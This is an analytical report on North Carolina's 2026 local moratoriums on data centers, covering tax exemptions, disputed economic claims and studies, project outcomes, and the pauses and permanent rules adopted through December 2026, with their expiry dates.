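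Carolina Journal put the expected revenue from data centers under the repeal at $21.4 million for the 2026-27 fiscal year. The money goes to the state's General Fund, which pays for public services, so it does not lower anyone's power bill. Only the rates set by the commission can make data centers pay for the power plants.

### Governor Stein's position

Stein has moved from recruiting data centers to demanding that they pay more, but he has not endorsed a moratorium. In August 2025 he created the Energy Policy Task Force to recommend ways to manage rising demand, and he later asked it to review the tax exemptions. He told the group that the exemptions had made sense for a new industry but that "those days are long gone," Inside Climate News reported.

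In June, Gov. Stein proposed accepting no new applications for the exemptions after 2026 and ending them entirely by 2033 (Wagner (2026), *Gov. Stein proposes phasing out North Carolina's tax incentives for data centers*). Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition responded that the plan "sends a signal that North Carolina is closed for business," according to E&E News' *Data centers push back on North Carolina’s tax plan*. The budget Stein signed in July fell far short of his proposal.

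*North Carolina Legislature tests governor with data center bill* (Skibell, 2026) described how Senate Bill 730 put Stein in a difficult position. He supported new restrictions on data centers, but the bill also targeted the state's goal of carbon neutrality by 2050. Because the Senate has not acted on the bill, Stein has not had to choose between signing and vetoing it.

He got part of what he wanted from the commission in November, because the tariff is binding. He had also asked for a program that would let data centers choose and pay for their own power sources. The commission has again put off a version of that idea, which would let technology companies build their own renewable energy (Canary Media's *North Carolina utility regulators punt on clean transition tariff*).

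Stein's public position on a freeze did not change after the November elections. A week after the vote, NC WARN was still pressing him for one in the release by Heilman. That month, the group's website also carried a News & Observer headline about an estimate from Stein's office that data centers could cost the state's consumers $50 billion by 2050. Who pays for the power will depend largely on cost rules that the commission has not finished.

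There is no known legislative vote on Senate Bill 730 or House Bill 1189 since August. Both bills will expire with the current General Assembly, so supporters will have to introduce new ones after the next General Assembly convenes in January 2027. Charlotte's pause runs until October 2027, so the city may still get the state action it is waiting for.

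## August 2026: the dispute over consequences for the whole state

In late August, Carolina Journal reported on how the local moratoriums might affect North Carolina as a whole. Business leaders and two state legislators expected them to drive investment away, while an energy analyst doubted that they would have much effect. The report cited no study and named no project that had left because of a moratorium.

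### The claims and who made them

Gary Salamido, who leads the North Carolina Chamber, a statewide business association, argued that a pause sends investors a message even if it blocks no project. "Capital flows where it is wanted and stays where it's welcome," he said, adding that a patchwork of federal, state and local rules makes it harder for companies to invest.

In an April opinion piece that Carolina Journal quoted, Republican Reps. David Willis and Jeff McNeely argued that if North Carolina doesn't build data centers, other places will, and the jobs and tax revenue will go to Virginia or Georgia. They also said Americans' personal data could end up in China.

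Jon Sanders, who directs the John Locke Foundation's Center for Food, Power, and Life, expected the pauses to have much less effect, because few places have enough reliable power, transmission capacity, water and suitable land to host a data center. He thought a pause at a viable site "may delay a project or push it into a neighboring jurisdiction" and add uncertainty to an already difficult search. Rania Masri of the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network took the spread of pauses as proof that data centers are not inevitable.

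Sanders works for the John Locke Foundation, which publishes Carolina Journal. On its website, the outlet describes itself as a "non-partisan news service of the John Locke Foundation" with a free-market, limited-government perspective. The foundation has listed Donald Bryson as both its president and the outlet's publisher. These ties are a reason to check the report's claims, but the foundation's own expert doubts that pauses matter much.

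In June, Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Carolina Public Press that moratoriums would signal that an area is "closed for business" to data centers and other large projects.

### Where the claims conflict

If most pauses cover places that no developer wanted, as Sanders believes, they can't push many projects into Virginia or Georgia. Salamido's argument could still hold because it concerns investors' impressions, and a pause in a county with no projects could deter a company from building elsewhere in the state. Evidence for this would be companies that changed their plans because of North Carolina's reputation.

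If a moratorium displaces a project from Surry County to the county next door, Surry loses the tax revenue but the state loses very little. By the North State Journal's September count, 86 of North Carolina's 100 counties had no county moratorium. A developer could avoid one without leaving the state if another county had the electricity and land for the project.

Masri's claim and the legislators' prediction could both be true, since residents may keep a data center out of one county and the same company may then build it in another.

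### What happened to individual projects

The best-documented disputes of 2026 suggest that the pauses themselves stopped very little.

| Project | Local pause | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Natelli, Apex | Adopted after the withdrawal | Withdrawn by mid-March |
| Energy Storage Solutions, Edgecombe County, 900 MW | Hearing scheduled | Withdrawn in July |
| Hyperscale project, Rural Hall | None | Forsyth County refused the rezoning in July |
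| American Tower, Charlotte, 3 MW | In force | On hold |
| Three other Charlotte projects, at least 712 MW | In force, with exemptions | Free to proceed |
| Edged Energy, Rowan County | In force, with an exemption | Site work under way |
| Eco TIP West, Chatham County, 750 MW | In force | Exempted by a judge by mid-September |
| Two projects in Yadkinville | County pause does not affect them | Moving forward in August |
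| Project Delta, Stokes County | Rejected | Approved again in September |
| Amazon, Richmond County, $10 billion | None known | Under construction |

Three of these developers withdrew or lost a vote while no pause was in force. In the fall, American Tower's small data center was the only project that a pause was clearly still holding up. A pause may also hold up Greensboro's Dream Center, but WFDD described that project as already long delayed. The table leaves out developers who never announced a project, and it probably overrepresents controversial projects because they attract reporters.

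After its August hearing, Yadkin County adopted a two-year pause instead of the one-year pause it had been considering. Laissle (2026) reports in *Yadkinville data center projects not affected by county moratorium* that the Yadkinville projects could still continue. This is probably because they are inside town limits.

The best evidence that the prospect of a pause can drive investment away comes from Edgecombe County, east of Raleigh. In November 2025, county commissioners added data centers to the uses the county's zoning permits, Carolina Public Press reported. Energy Storage Solutions, a company in nearby Rocky Mount, planned a $19.2 billion data center campus at Kingsboro Business Park. At 900 MW, the campus would have exceeded the combined capacity of all the data centers then operating in the state, about 800 MW.

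Residents organized against it. In *Updates On the Fight Against Data Centers*, Masri (2025) described speaking at one of their meetings that November. In June 2026 the commissioners scheduled a hearing on a two-year moratorium, and in early July the company withdrew its offer for the land. Its president said the backers wanted the company to pursue its projects in "friendlier communities," according to TMC Insight's *Energy Storage Solutions Drops $19.2 Billion North Carolina Data Center* (2026).

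This is the reaction Salamido warned about, but the company was explaining the failure of its own plan, and it did not separate the effect of the proposed pause from that of the opposition behind it. The town council in Tarboro, the county seat, had rejected another application from the company 6-1 the previous September, about nine months before the commissioners scheduled their hearing. In Sound Rivers' *Developer withdraws offer for data-center land purchase* (2026), Katey Zimmerman, who monitors the local river for an environmental group, gave residents all the credit for the withdrawal. The president, as quoted, also did not name the friendlier communities, so it is unclear whether North Carolina lost the investment.

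Edgecombe itself could lose about $115 million a year in tax revenue. This estimate applies a tax rate of 60 cents per $100 of value to $19.2 billion of taxable property, and assumes the company would find the money and customers to build all of it. The county may also struggle to replace the project. Carolina Public Press found that data center developers seemed to be the only companies interested in Kingsboro after an earlier manufacturer's plans fell through.

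Developers who withdraw a proposal do not always abandon the project. On August 16, ABC11's *Raleigh data center proposal withdrawn after community opposition* (2026) reported that a 100,000-square-foot project in southeast Raleigh would not move forward because the applicant had withdrawn its request for the city to annex the land. Five days later the developer, RadiusDC, said it was not abandoning the project, and it still had a contract to buy the site, according to ABC11's *Developer says southeast Raleigh data center plans still on track* (2026).

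Amazon's campus in Richmond County supports Sanders' view that power matters more than local pauses. At the end of August, Amazon and Duke Energy had approval to run more than 600 diesel generators there (WSOC-TV, *Amazon, Duke Energy get green light for Richmond County generators*, 2026). But in September the state's utilities commission rejected a 250 MW gas plant that Duke wanted mainly for the campus. The commissioners who voted no said Duke had not shown how it would protect other customers from the cost (Skibell, *Citing Trump, GOP regulators reject gas plant for Amazon data center*, 2026).

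The wait for power also limits how much a pause can delay a project. Duke did not expect to supply Eco TIP West's project in Chatham County before 2028, so a pause that ended in February 2027 might have delayed the project only slightly, even without the judge's exemption.

### Whether investment goes to other states

Developers are unlikely to escape local moratoriums by moving to Georgia. The law firm Thompson Hine counts at least 12 Georgia jurisdictions with pauses, and researchers at Georgia Tech found almost 40. In October 2025, the state's public broadcaster reported eight pauses since March (GPB, 2025). At the time, developers were building 26 data centers within 60 miles of Atlanta and planning another 52.

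Georgia has had a data center boom alongside pauses, but the pauses may still have had an effect. Some developers probably had their approvals before the pauses began, and nobody knows how many more would have applied without them.

Other states are adding restrictions too. New York has imposed a one-year moratorium on permits for the largest facilities, and in August Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered a freeze on approvals for data centers seeking grid connections until the state finishes an audit, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that most states have at least one city or county that has moved to pause construction. If developers face pauses in most states, North Carolina is less likely to stand out for its own. But Aton also found that varying local rules add time and expense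 to projects, which supports Salamido's complaint about a patchwork.

Some opponents of data centers agree with the legislators that projects move elsewhere when a community resists them. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, cites a project that moved across the state line after meeting resistance in Memphis, though one case does not establish how often this happens. Because projects can move, the institute wants a national moratorium, while Willis and McNeely want to avoid moratoriums altogether.

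Masri has good evidence that residents can stop or delay individual projects. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) cites a New York Times count of 48 projects, worth at least $156 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in 2025. But that total combines cancellations with delays, and some of the developers may have built elsewhere.

The legislators' warning about China is weaker than their warning about Virginia. A developer who leaves North Carolina for Virginia still builds in the United States, and a county's zoning does not determine where a phone or doorbell company stores its customers' data.

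Salamido's claim about reputation is hard to test because investors had several reasons to reconsider North Carolina in the same months. The Data Center Coalition had used the same "closed for business" language about Governor Stein's plan to end tax exemptions, and the legislature repealed one exemption in July. If a company had chosen Virginia in August, either the taxes or the moratoriums could explain the choice.

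Salamido's premise is sound. The Central Pines Regional Council (2026), which advises local governments around Raleigh and Durham, reports that large operators value clear zoning and reliable timelines. A pause makes both less certain, but written standards at the end of it could give operators more certainty than they had before.

The claim that pauses scare off other industries has less support. Rob Nanfelt, the Charlotte building industry leader who distrusted the council's intentions, told Fahey that the council's recent record seemed "very anti-business." One of his examples was a pair of rezonings that included affordable or workforce housing, but the council eventually approved both. No company outside the data center industry is known to have avoided North Carolina because of the pauses.

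### The $1.3 billion tax figure

Diorio's figure of more than $1.3 billion in state and local taxes for 2024 matches the estimate in *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026), a study that the accounting firm PwC prepared for the Data Center Coalition. PwC estimated $1,391 million for North Carolina, with $879 million going to the state and $512 million to local governments.

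PwC used an input-output model, which estimates how spending in one industry spreads to others. The total has three parts:

- **Direct effects:** taxes from the data center industry itself.
- **Indirect effects:** taxes from its suppliers, such as construction firms and utilities.
- **Induced effects:** taxes that result when workers in the industry and its suppliers spend their wages.

The $1,391 million can include the sales tax on lunch bought by an electrician who wires a data center. PwC doesn't separate the direct taxes from the rest. The industry directly accounted for 35% of the economic output in the study, and 35% of the taxes would be about $490 million.

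The PwC study attributes 25,750 direct jobs in North Carolina to the industry, including jobs at other technology companies that provide related services. That is about 277 jobs for each of the 93 data centers operating in June 2026. By comparison, Core Scientific's Marble plant employed just over 30 people when it was a cryptocurrency mine.

A rough property tax estimate also suggests that the buildings and equipment account for only a small part of the total. According to the North Carolina Department of Commerce's *Sales & Use Tax Exemptions for Data Centers* (2026), operators in the state replace $358 million to $537 million of equipment a year, about 13% of their equipment. That implies that all their equipment is worth $2.8 billion to $4.1 billion. Taxed at 60 cents per $100 of value, it would bring local governments $17 million to $25 million a year. Land and buildings would add to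 that, but probably far too little to reach $512 million.

About 40% of the 117,280 jobs that PwC attributes to the industry in North Carolina come from capital spending, so they depend on companies continuing to build and buy equipment. PwC estimated the spending from national industry research because the Census Bureau had not released figures by industry. Jobs of this kind grew by 58% to 64% in each of North Carolina, Ohio, Oregon, Wyoming and North Dakota. Such similar growth in very different states suggests that PwC divided a national estimate among them rather than measuring construction in each.

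Models like this one estimate gross effects, as Hicks explains in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*. They count every data center job as new to the region, even if the worker would otherwise have had another job there. PwC describes its results as activity that the industry supports, not activity it creates. The $1.3 billion is also a poor measure of what pauses could cost, because pauses don't close existing data centers.

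NC Chamber's *Data Centers and North Carolina's Competitive Future* makes the $1.39 billion figure sound more impressive than it is by describing it as enough to fund "nearly half of North Carolina's education services." PwC's comparison excluded elementary, secondary and higher education.

### Jobs and taxes at existing sites

Studies that compare counties give a better idea of how many jobs a data center adds. *New evidence on data center employment effects*, a Brookings study by Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, compares places where developers built data centers with places where they announced one and then canceled it. This is fairer than a comparison with all other counties, because counties that attract data centers were already growing faster.

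Bahar and Wright found that a first large data center raised employment in data processing by 56% over a decade, or roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages did not change, and home prices rose by 2% to 5%. The researchers also found that power, land and fiber-optic connections determine where the largest companies build, which supports Sanders' argument about sites. The employment data end in 2024, so they may not reflect the largest new AI campuses.

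*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* also found gains, including in total employment and payroll. The study compared counties by how easily companies could build or connect to long-distance fiber networks, to separate the effect of data centers from growth that would have happened anyway. The gains may be smaller in places like Edgecombe and Stokes, since Yue and Zeng argue in *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers* that rural regions benefit less.

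For a rural county, tax revenue is usually the stronger reason to want a data center. Apple accounts for about 4.7% of the taxable property value in Catawba County, according to the Chamber, and UNC Media Hub reported that the company's taxes helped the town of Maiden build a town hall and a fire station. Data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, paid $733 million in property taxes in 2024, a third of the county's total, according to *How do data centers benefit the state's economy?*, a handout on the Minnesota House of Representatives' website. A North Carolina county with one campus should expect far less.

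Public records don't show how many jobs North Carolina's data centers provide in total or how much tax they pay. The state's tax exemptions for data centers require at least $75 million in private investment but no minimum number of jobs, while Virginia requires 50 new jobs. Operators don't have to report how much tax they avoid. When reporters asked Microsoft how much it had avoided, the company referred them to a web page about its investments, according to Mother Jones (2026).

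### Comparing places with and without restrictions

No known study isolates the effect of local pauses in Georgia or Virginia. The closest evidence is national. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) matched 2,191 projects with 603 local restrictions, mostly from 2026. Its main comparison covers 898 projects with a known county and announcement month.

By October 2026, developers had started building 16% of the projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of their announcement, compared with 47% of other projects. Most of that gap reflects timing, because 86 of the 110 projects in the first group were announced in 2026, which gave their developers at most ten months to begin.

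After Miklian adjusted for announcement month and size, the gap shrank from 31 percentage points to about 8. The 95% confidence interval runs from 17 points fewer construction starts to 2 points more, so the restrictions could have had a substantial effect or none.

Cancellations are also hard to interpret. Developers canceled 24 of the 110 projects: ten before their county's first restriction, six in the same month as it, and eight afterward. The restrictions could not have caused the ten earlier cancellations, though the prospect of them might have.

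Companies withdrew some North Carolina projects before a moratorium was in place, which could bias comparisons between places with and without moratoriums in either direction. The Apex project was already gone before the town's pause, so crediting the pause with stopping it would overstate the effect. In Edgecombe, the company withdrew when the county had only scheduled a hearing. Counting that project as a cancellation in a place without a pause could understate the effect, because the proposed moratorium may have helped cause the withdrawal.

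Counting exempt projects makes pauses look less effective at stopping the projects they cover. Miklian's comparison treats a project as restricted if any government in its county adopted a restriction, even one that didn't apply to the project. The Yadkinville projects could therefore count as restricted if the county's pause came within six months of their announcement.

In the study's most surprising result, developers had started 17 of the 71 projects in counties where residents organized before the restriction, but only one of the 39 in counties where Miklian found no earlier organized opposition. This may also be because a moratorium could no longer stop some of the projects. Miklian suggests that a permit application gives residents something specific to oppose but may also protect the project from a later moratorium. Residents in Rowan County followed that pattern, organizing after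 Edged Energy's project no longer needed the commissioners' approval.

Miklian found no recorded project in 256 of the 445 counties with restrictions, which gives some support to Sanders' point about unsuitable sites. Some of those restrictions may still have discouraged developers, but a company that quietly rejects a site usually leaves no public record.

The study does not trace where developers went after a cancellation, so it cannot test the claims by Sanders, Willis and McNeely that projects move elsewhere. To test them, researchers would need to identify each company's next site and find out whether the company had planned to build there anyway.

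## Late August to December 2026: new pauses, refusals and the first permanent rules

Durham County and the town of Cary both adopted moratoriums in the last week of August, despite business groups' warnings that such pauses would drive investment away. Raleigh, the state capital, followed in October, and Mooresville in November. During the same months, Forsyth and Davidson counties refused to pause. By early December, no place that paused data centers in 2026 was known to have written permanent rules, although several places that never paused had written some.

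### Four pauses in the Triangle

Orange and Chatham counties, Apex and Hillsborough had all adopted pauses by June. All four are in the Research Triangle, the region around Raleigh, Durham and Chapel Hill. The city of Durham adopted a 60-day pause in May and now has one that lasts until May 2027, according to WFAE's *Durham County joins a growing list of areas* (2026).

| Place | Adopted in 2026 | Ends | What the pause stops |
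|---|---|---|---|
| City of Durham | May, for 60 days at first | May 2027 | New data centers |
| Durham County | August 24, 4-1 | May 2027 | New or expanded data centers above 100,000 square feet, and possibly some smaller ones |
| Cary | August 27, unanimous | February 2028 | Data centers of 1 MW or more |
| Raleigh | October 6, 7-1 | April 6, 2027 | "Major" data centers |

More than 60 people spoke at Durham County's hearing (Durham County (2026)). Residents asked the commissioners to drop the exemption for smaller data centers, and some wanted a 32-month pause. A speaker for Research Triangle Park, a business campus with about 400 companies and 55,000 employees, asked the board to pass the nine-month proposal as written (ABC11's *Durham County leaders weigh data center moratorium with exemptions through 2027* (2026)). Nida Allam, the only one of the five commissioners to vote against the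 moratorium, did so because she objected to the exemption, not because she opposed a pause.

The exemption covers a kind of data center the county already has. Deputy County Manager Maurice Jones (2026), in *Durham Board of County Commissioners Approve Data Center Moratorium*, estimated that Durham County has 15 to 20 data centers, most of them serving a single company or nearby users. The board had considered banning all data centers but worried that a full ban would hold back companies that need small ones, especially in and around the park.

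It is unclear how many projects the exemption covers. Jones describes it only in terms of size, but WFAE reported that an exempt data center must also use closed-loop cooling and have no diesel backup generators. The board may have added those conditions when it approved the moratorium "with modifications." If all three conditions apply, few projects will qualify, because diesel generators are the industry's usual source of backup power.

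*Durham County Passes Data Center Moratorium, Keeps the 100,000 Square Foot Exemption*, by the river conservation group Haw River Assembly, argues that floor area is a poor guide to a data center's effect on a river, because water demand depends on megawatts. The projects on Charlotte's June list support this argument. Digital Realty's uptown building would draw about 73 watts per square foot, and the PowerHouse campus 240 to 400. At those rates, a 100,000-square-foot data center could draw from 7 MW to 40 MW. Greensboro's moratorium, which has a 10 MW threshold, would allow a 7 MW data center but stop a 40 MW one.

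Commissioner Larissa Williamson doubted that Durham County could enforce a limit on electricity, since it has no authority over electrical use. That is a good objection to a permanent cap on a data center's electricity use, but it matters less for a pause, because staff only need to know how much power a developer plans to request to decide whether to accept an application.

Cary, a large town next to Raleigh, approved a temporary pause on data center development that exempts only data centers below 1 MW. The original proposal exempted those below 25 MW, but the council lowered the threshold, according to ABC11's *Cary approves temporary pause on data center development* (2026). As a result, the pause covers projects the size of American Tower's 3 MW data center in Charlotte.

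Cary's development code does not specifically regulate data centers. The town plans to study where to allow them, how large they may be, and whether its water and electric infrastructure can support them. Councilwoman Lori Bush called the 18-month pause "a small price to pay." Councilwoman Carissa Johnson voted for it but was uncomfortable with stopping all data centers in a town that promotes itself as embracing technology.

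Raleigh's six-month pause came after the developer RadiusDC withdrew its request for the city to annex land near Jones Sausage Road, according to Direct Message News' *Raleigh will vote October 6 on a six-month data center moratorium* (2026). Rivadeneira's *Concejo Municipal de Raleigh frena por seis meses un proyecto* (2026) describes the pause as stopping a single project, but the City of Raleigh's *City Council to Hold Public Hearing on Temporary Moratorium* (2026) describes a halt to approvals for major data centers in general. RadiusDC had already withdrawn its annexation request, so the city had no request to pause, but if the company's project counts as major, it will have to wait until the pause ends.

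Community groups in Raleigh asked for 32 months, the same length that speakers had requested in Greensboro and Durham County. The repeated figure suggests that the campaigns were coordinating. Raleigh's council instead adopted a six-month pause with a detailed timetable, which DoRaleigh's *Raleigh City Council Recap October 6, 2026* (2026) sets out:

- November 16: draft rules available for public comment
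- December 8 and January 12: Planning Commission meetings
- February 2: the commission's report to the council
- March 2: public hearing
- April 6: final vote, on the day the pause ends

If the council postpones its final vote by even one meeting, it will have to extend the moratorium or the old rules will apply again.

Durham County expects a draft ordinance in December and plans to adopt rules by May. City and county staff are also working with the Central Pines Regional Council on a model ordinance that other local governments could use. The model could shorten the work for all of them, which makes Cary's 18-month pause harder to justify. Cary is taking three times as long as Raleigh to answer many of the same questions, though its schedule includes time for public consultation and regional coordination.

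### Mooresville

Mooresville, north of Charlotte, adopted a 12-month pause on November 2. Developers had already withdrawn their plan for a very large data center there, according to WSOC-TV's *Mooresville approves 12-month ban on new data centers* (2026). As in Apex, the pause could not have stopped that project, but it gives the town time to review its zoning standards before another developer applies.

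Mooresville cited electricity demand, water use and noise, and noted that many other places in the state had recently adopted moratoriums. Its moratorium is the most recent one known as of early December.

### Forsyth County and other refusals

In Forsyth County, Commissioner Dan Besse drafted a 180-day pause on large data centers and a plan to review possible safeguards. The proposal did not have enough support to reach a public hearing (Montgomery, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data-center moratorium; Besse’s draft details proposed safeguards*), so the commissioners never voted on adopting the pause. Laissle reported that the proposal failed after the county attorney raised concerns about legal challenges.

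That caution is understandable, since a judge had exempted Eco TIP West from Chatham County's pause only weeks earlier. But Eco TIP could point to earlier approvals and heavy spending. In Forsyth, the commissioners had already refused the Rural Hall rezoning, and no other large project is known to have had a similar claim. Neighboring Davie County had adopted a one-year pause.

The down-zoning law protects data centers' existing by-right status in many of the county's districts, so doubt about what the county could do with a 180-day pause would have been a better reason to refuse it. The pause could still have given staff time to write noise or lighting standards.

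The commissioners are not known to have adopted an alternative to Besse's proposal. They can still refuse a rezoning, as they did in Rural Hall, but a developer with a by-right project can apply now and keep the right to build under the current rules even if they later change.

In October, Davidson County's commissioners chose stricter rules over a moratorium after hours of debate and heated public comment, Laissle reported. Lee County and Sanford, its county seat, also updated their rules. A public notice there said a moratorium would create a "legal quagmire," according to WFAE. That claim is too broad as a general statement of the law, but it is more reasonable in Lee County, where a project was already under way.

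Supporters said Sanford's rules would help the area compete for technology investment, while some residents still wanted a moratorium, according to Star 102.5 FM's *Sanford NC Data Center Rules UDO Spark Community Debate*. Environmental advocates worried about water quality because utility improvements could be years away.

Before Alamance County's commissioners adopted their one-year pause in August, county attorney Rik Stevens warned them that they could face legal trouble if they used a moratorium as an indirect ban. "There has to be some action on the county's part," he said, according to Alamance News. That is close to what the statute requires, so a county can reduce its legal risk by doing the work it promised, without giving up on a pause.

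### Short pauses that became long ones

Most of the known short pauses have led to longer ones, although a short pause should be the first to produce permanent rules. Durham's 60-day pause became one of about a year. Surry County followed its 60-day pause with a two-year one, Kings Mountain's 182-day pause became a year, and Charlotte's 150-day pause became more than 16 months. That record is a reason to doubt Raleigh's six-month schedule, even though the schedule is more detailed than most.

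Hillsborough probably belongs on the same list. Its first pause ran from May 28 to July 27. Town of Hillsborough's *Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratoria on Development Approvals for Data Centers* (2026), which was on the town board's June 22 agenda, would extend the pause until May 27, 2027, or until the town adopts new rules. The extension is likely but unconfirmed, because the agenda copy leaves the votes blank and WFAE's later list of Triangle pauses omits the town.

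The ordinance defines a data center broadly enough to include a dedicated space within a building. It exempts server rooms that support a hospital, office, school or similar use on the same site, provided they don't mainly serve outside customers. A hospital can therefore replace its servers without waiting a year. Charlotte makes much the same distinction.

In its findings, Hillsborough names an alternative to a pause, amending its rules immediately, and calls it impractical. This makes its findings stronger on this point than some of its neighbors'. Apex says only that it looked for alternatives "but found none" (Town of Apex, 2026). Eco TIP's lawsuit challenges almost identical wording in Chatham County's ordinance, so a developer who sues Apex could make the same argument.

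The extension is the weak part of Hillsborough's ordinance. The statute requires the town to identify new facts to justify an extension, but the town identified none since May and explained only that staff need more time. It could have avoided this problem by adopting a one-year pause at the start. A lawsuit is unlikely, though, because there are no data center applications in town.

Brevard's 90-day pause was due to end by July. No record of permanent rules or an extension has been found, although The Paper still listed the city among local pauses in late August. If the pause lapsed without new rules, Brevard again has no specific standards for data centers, as in March.

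### The permanent rules so far

Several local governments adopted permanent rules in 2026 without first pausing data centers. The table compares three of them with two earlier examples. Buncombe County wrote its rules after a pause on cryptocurrency mining, and Edgecombe County wrote its rules before it paused data centers.

| Place | Where data centers may go | Distance from homes | Noise | Water | Approval |
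|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buncombe County, November 2024 | Four zoning districts | 100 feet for cooling equipment and generators | No louder than before construction, and never above 55 decibels at the property line | No limit reported | Written standards for data centers of 5,000 square feet or more |
| Edgecombe County, November 2025 | General industrial district | None reported | 60 decibels at the property line | No limit reported | By right, with a neighborhood meeting |
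| Salisbury, June 2026 | Within city limits | None reported | Limited | Limited | Application under the new standards, which also limit size |
| Stokes County, July 2026 | Heavy manufacturing districts | No setbacks, according to critics | Too weak, according to critics | No limit reported | Conditional zoning |
| Randolph County, August 2026 | Land that commissioners agree to rezone | No minimum, but a study of effects within 1,000 feet of outdoor equipment | Level before construction or 60 decibels, whichever is higher | Certified closed loop and disclosure of daily use | Conditional zoning |

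Buncombe gives neighbors the clearest protection from noise and the only known minimum distance. Stokes and Randolph rely more on the commissioners' vote. Conditional zoning can produce strict or weak terms for a particular site, so neighbors depend on who holds office when the developer applies. In Stokes, the commissioners approved Project Delta again two months after they adopted their rules.

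Salisbury's city council adopted its text amendment on June 2 at the request of the developer building Flexential's data center. Anne Little, the city's community engagement director, called the change a framework for deciding what would be appropriate and denied that it was an "open door" policy, according to Carolina Public Press. The city also posted the project's public documents, answers to common questions and videos online.

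Salisbury's approach has a legal advantage because adding a use is much less likely to count as down-zoning than restricting one. A limit on water use is also more direct than Randolph's closed-loop requirement. But if Salisbury's limits prove too generous, tightening them could require the consent of every affected owner.

In November 2025, Edgecombe County's commissioners made data centers a by-right use in the general industrial district, according to Citizen Portal's *Edgecombe County OKs UDO change to allow data centers* (2025), an automated meeting summary. After Energy Storage Solutions withdrew its offer for land at Kingsboro Business Park in summer 2026, the commissioners voted 5-0 for a two-year pause (Sound Rivers' *Edgecombe Co passes 2 year data center moratorium*). The pause can stop new applications until 2028, but data centers will probably still be a by-right use on private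 industrial land after it ends.

Kingsboro itself is easier to control because the county owns the land that the company wanted. Even without a moratorium, the commissioners can keep a data center off that site by refusing to sell the land for one or by consenting, as its owner, to tighter zoning.

### Gates County and Wendell

Gates County and Wendell both have pauses due to expire in December 2026. Neither is known to have adopted permanent rules or extended its pause.

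Gates County's one-year pause dates from December 17, 2025. Charlotte's staff listed it as June 2025 in a table they showed the city council, but *North Carolina Moratoria* and the county's work in 2026 fit the December date better. At a workshop in May, Joe Horace, a data and energy specialist and former town manager, told residents and officials that data centers "are coming." He urged local leaders to decide what size and type of development they wanted, according to Citizen Portal's *Gates County workshop hears data-center briefing* (2026).

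The workshop is evidence that the county did at least part of the work it had promised, which would help it justify an extension. The county would also need new facts and enough time to advertise a hearing. For a December 17 hearing, the first newspaper notice would have to appear by December 7.

Gates County's *An Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium on Development Approvals for Data Centers* cites a recent increase in inquiries and potential applications. If the pause ends before the county adopts new rules, a company that has inquired and has plans ready could apply immediately and lock in the old rules.

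Wendell, a town east of Raleigh, has until December 31. To hold a hearing that day, it would have to publish its first notice by December 21.

### Pauses due to expire in 2027

At least 23 pauses are due to expire in 2027 if Hillsborough adopted its extension, 15 of them between February and May. Many local governments will therefore be deciding what to do next at the same time, during the new General Assembly's first months. The regional model ordinance could be especially useful then, because the pauses in Durham, Raleigh, Apex, and Durham, Orange and Chatham counties all end in that period.

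Asheville adopted a one-year pause on June 23, 2026, although no data centers had been proposed there. The city's *Data Centers Study* lists a public survey starting November 30 and online information sessions on December 1 and 9. Staff expect to bring a policy proposal to the council in summer 2027, but the pause ends in the first days of that summer. Unless staff finish early, the council will have to extend the pause or risk a gap before the new rules take effect.

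The town council in Franklin, in the mountains, voted unanimously for a 12-month pause on July 6 before an overflow crowd. Mayor Stacy Guffey said no board member wanted a data center in town, The Franklin Press reported in *Franklin approves data center moratorium*. A developer could cite that remark in court to argue that the town meant its pause as a ban.

The pauses in Cary and in Surry, Edgecombe and Yadkin counties last into 2028. The dates below apply unless a pause is extended further or repealed early. Where no exact end date is available, the dates are calculated from the day of the vote.

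- February 11: Chatham County and Canton
- February 14: Greensboro, which is considering six more months
- February 24: Kings Mountain, if its one-year pause counts from the original vote
- March 23: Boone
- April 6: Raleigh
- April 16: Clyde
- April 20: Rowan County
- April 21: Orange County and Swain County
- April 27: Apex
- May: Durham, Durham County and Harnett County
- May 27: Hillsborough, if the board approved its extension
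- June 8: Boiling Spring Lakes
- June 23: Asheville
- Early July: Davie County and Franklin
- August 17: Alamance County
- August 24: Hildebran
- October 18: Charlotte
- November 2: Mooresville
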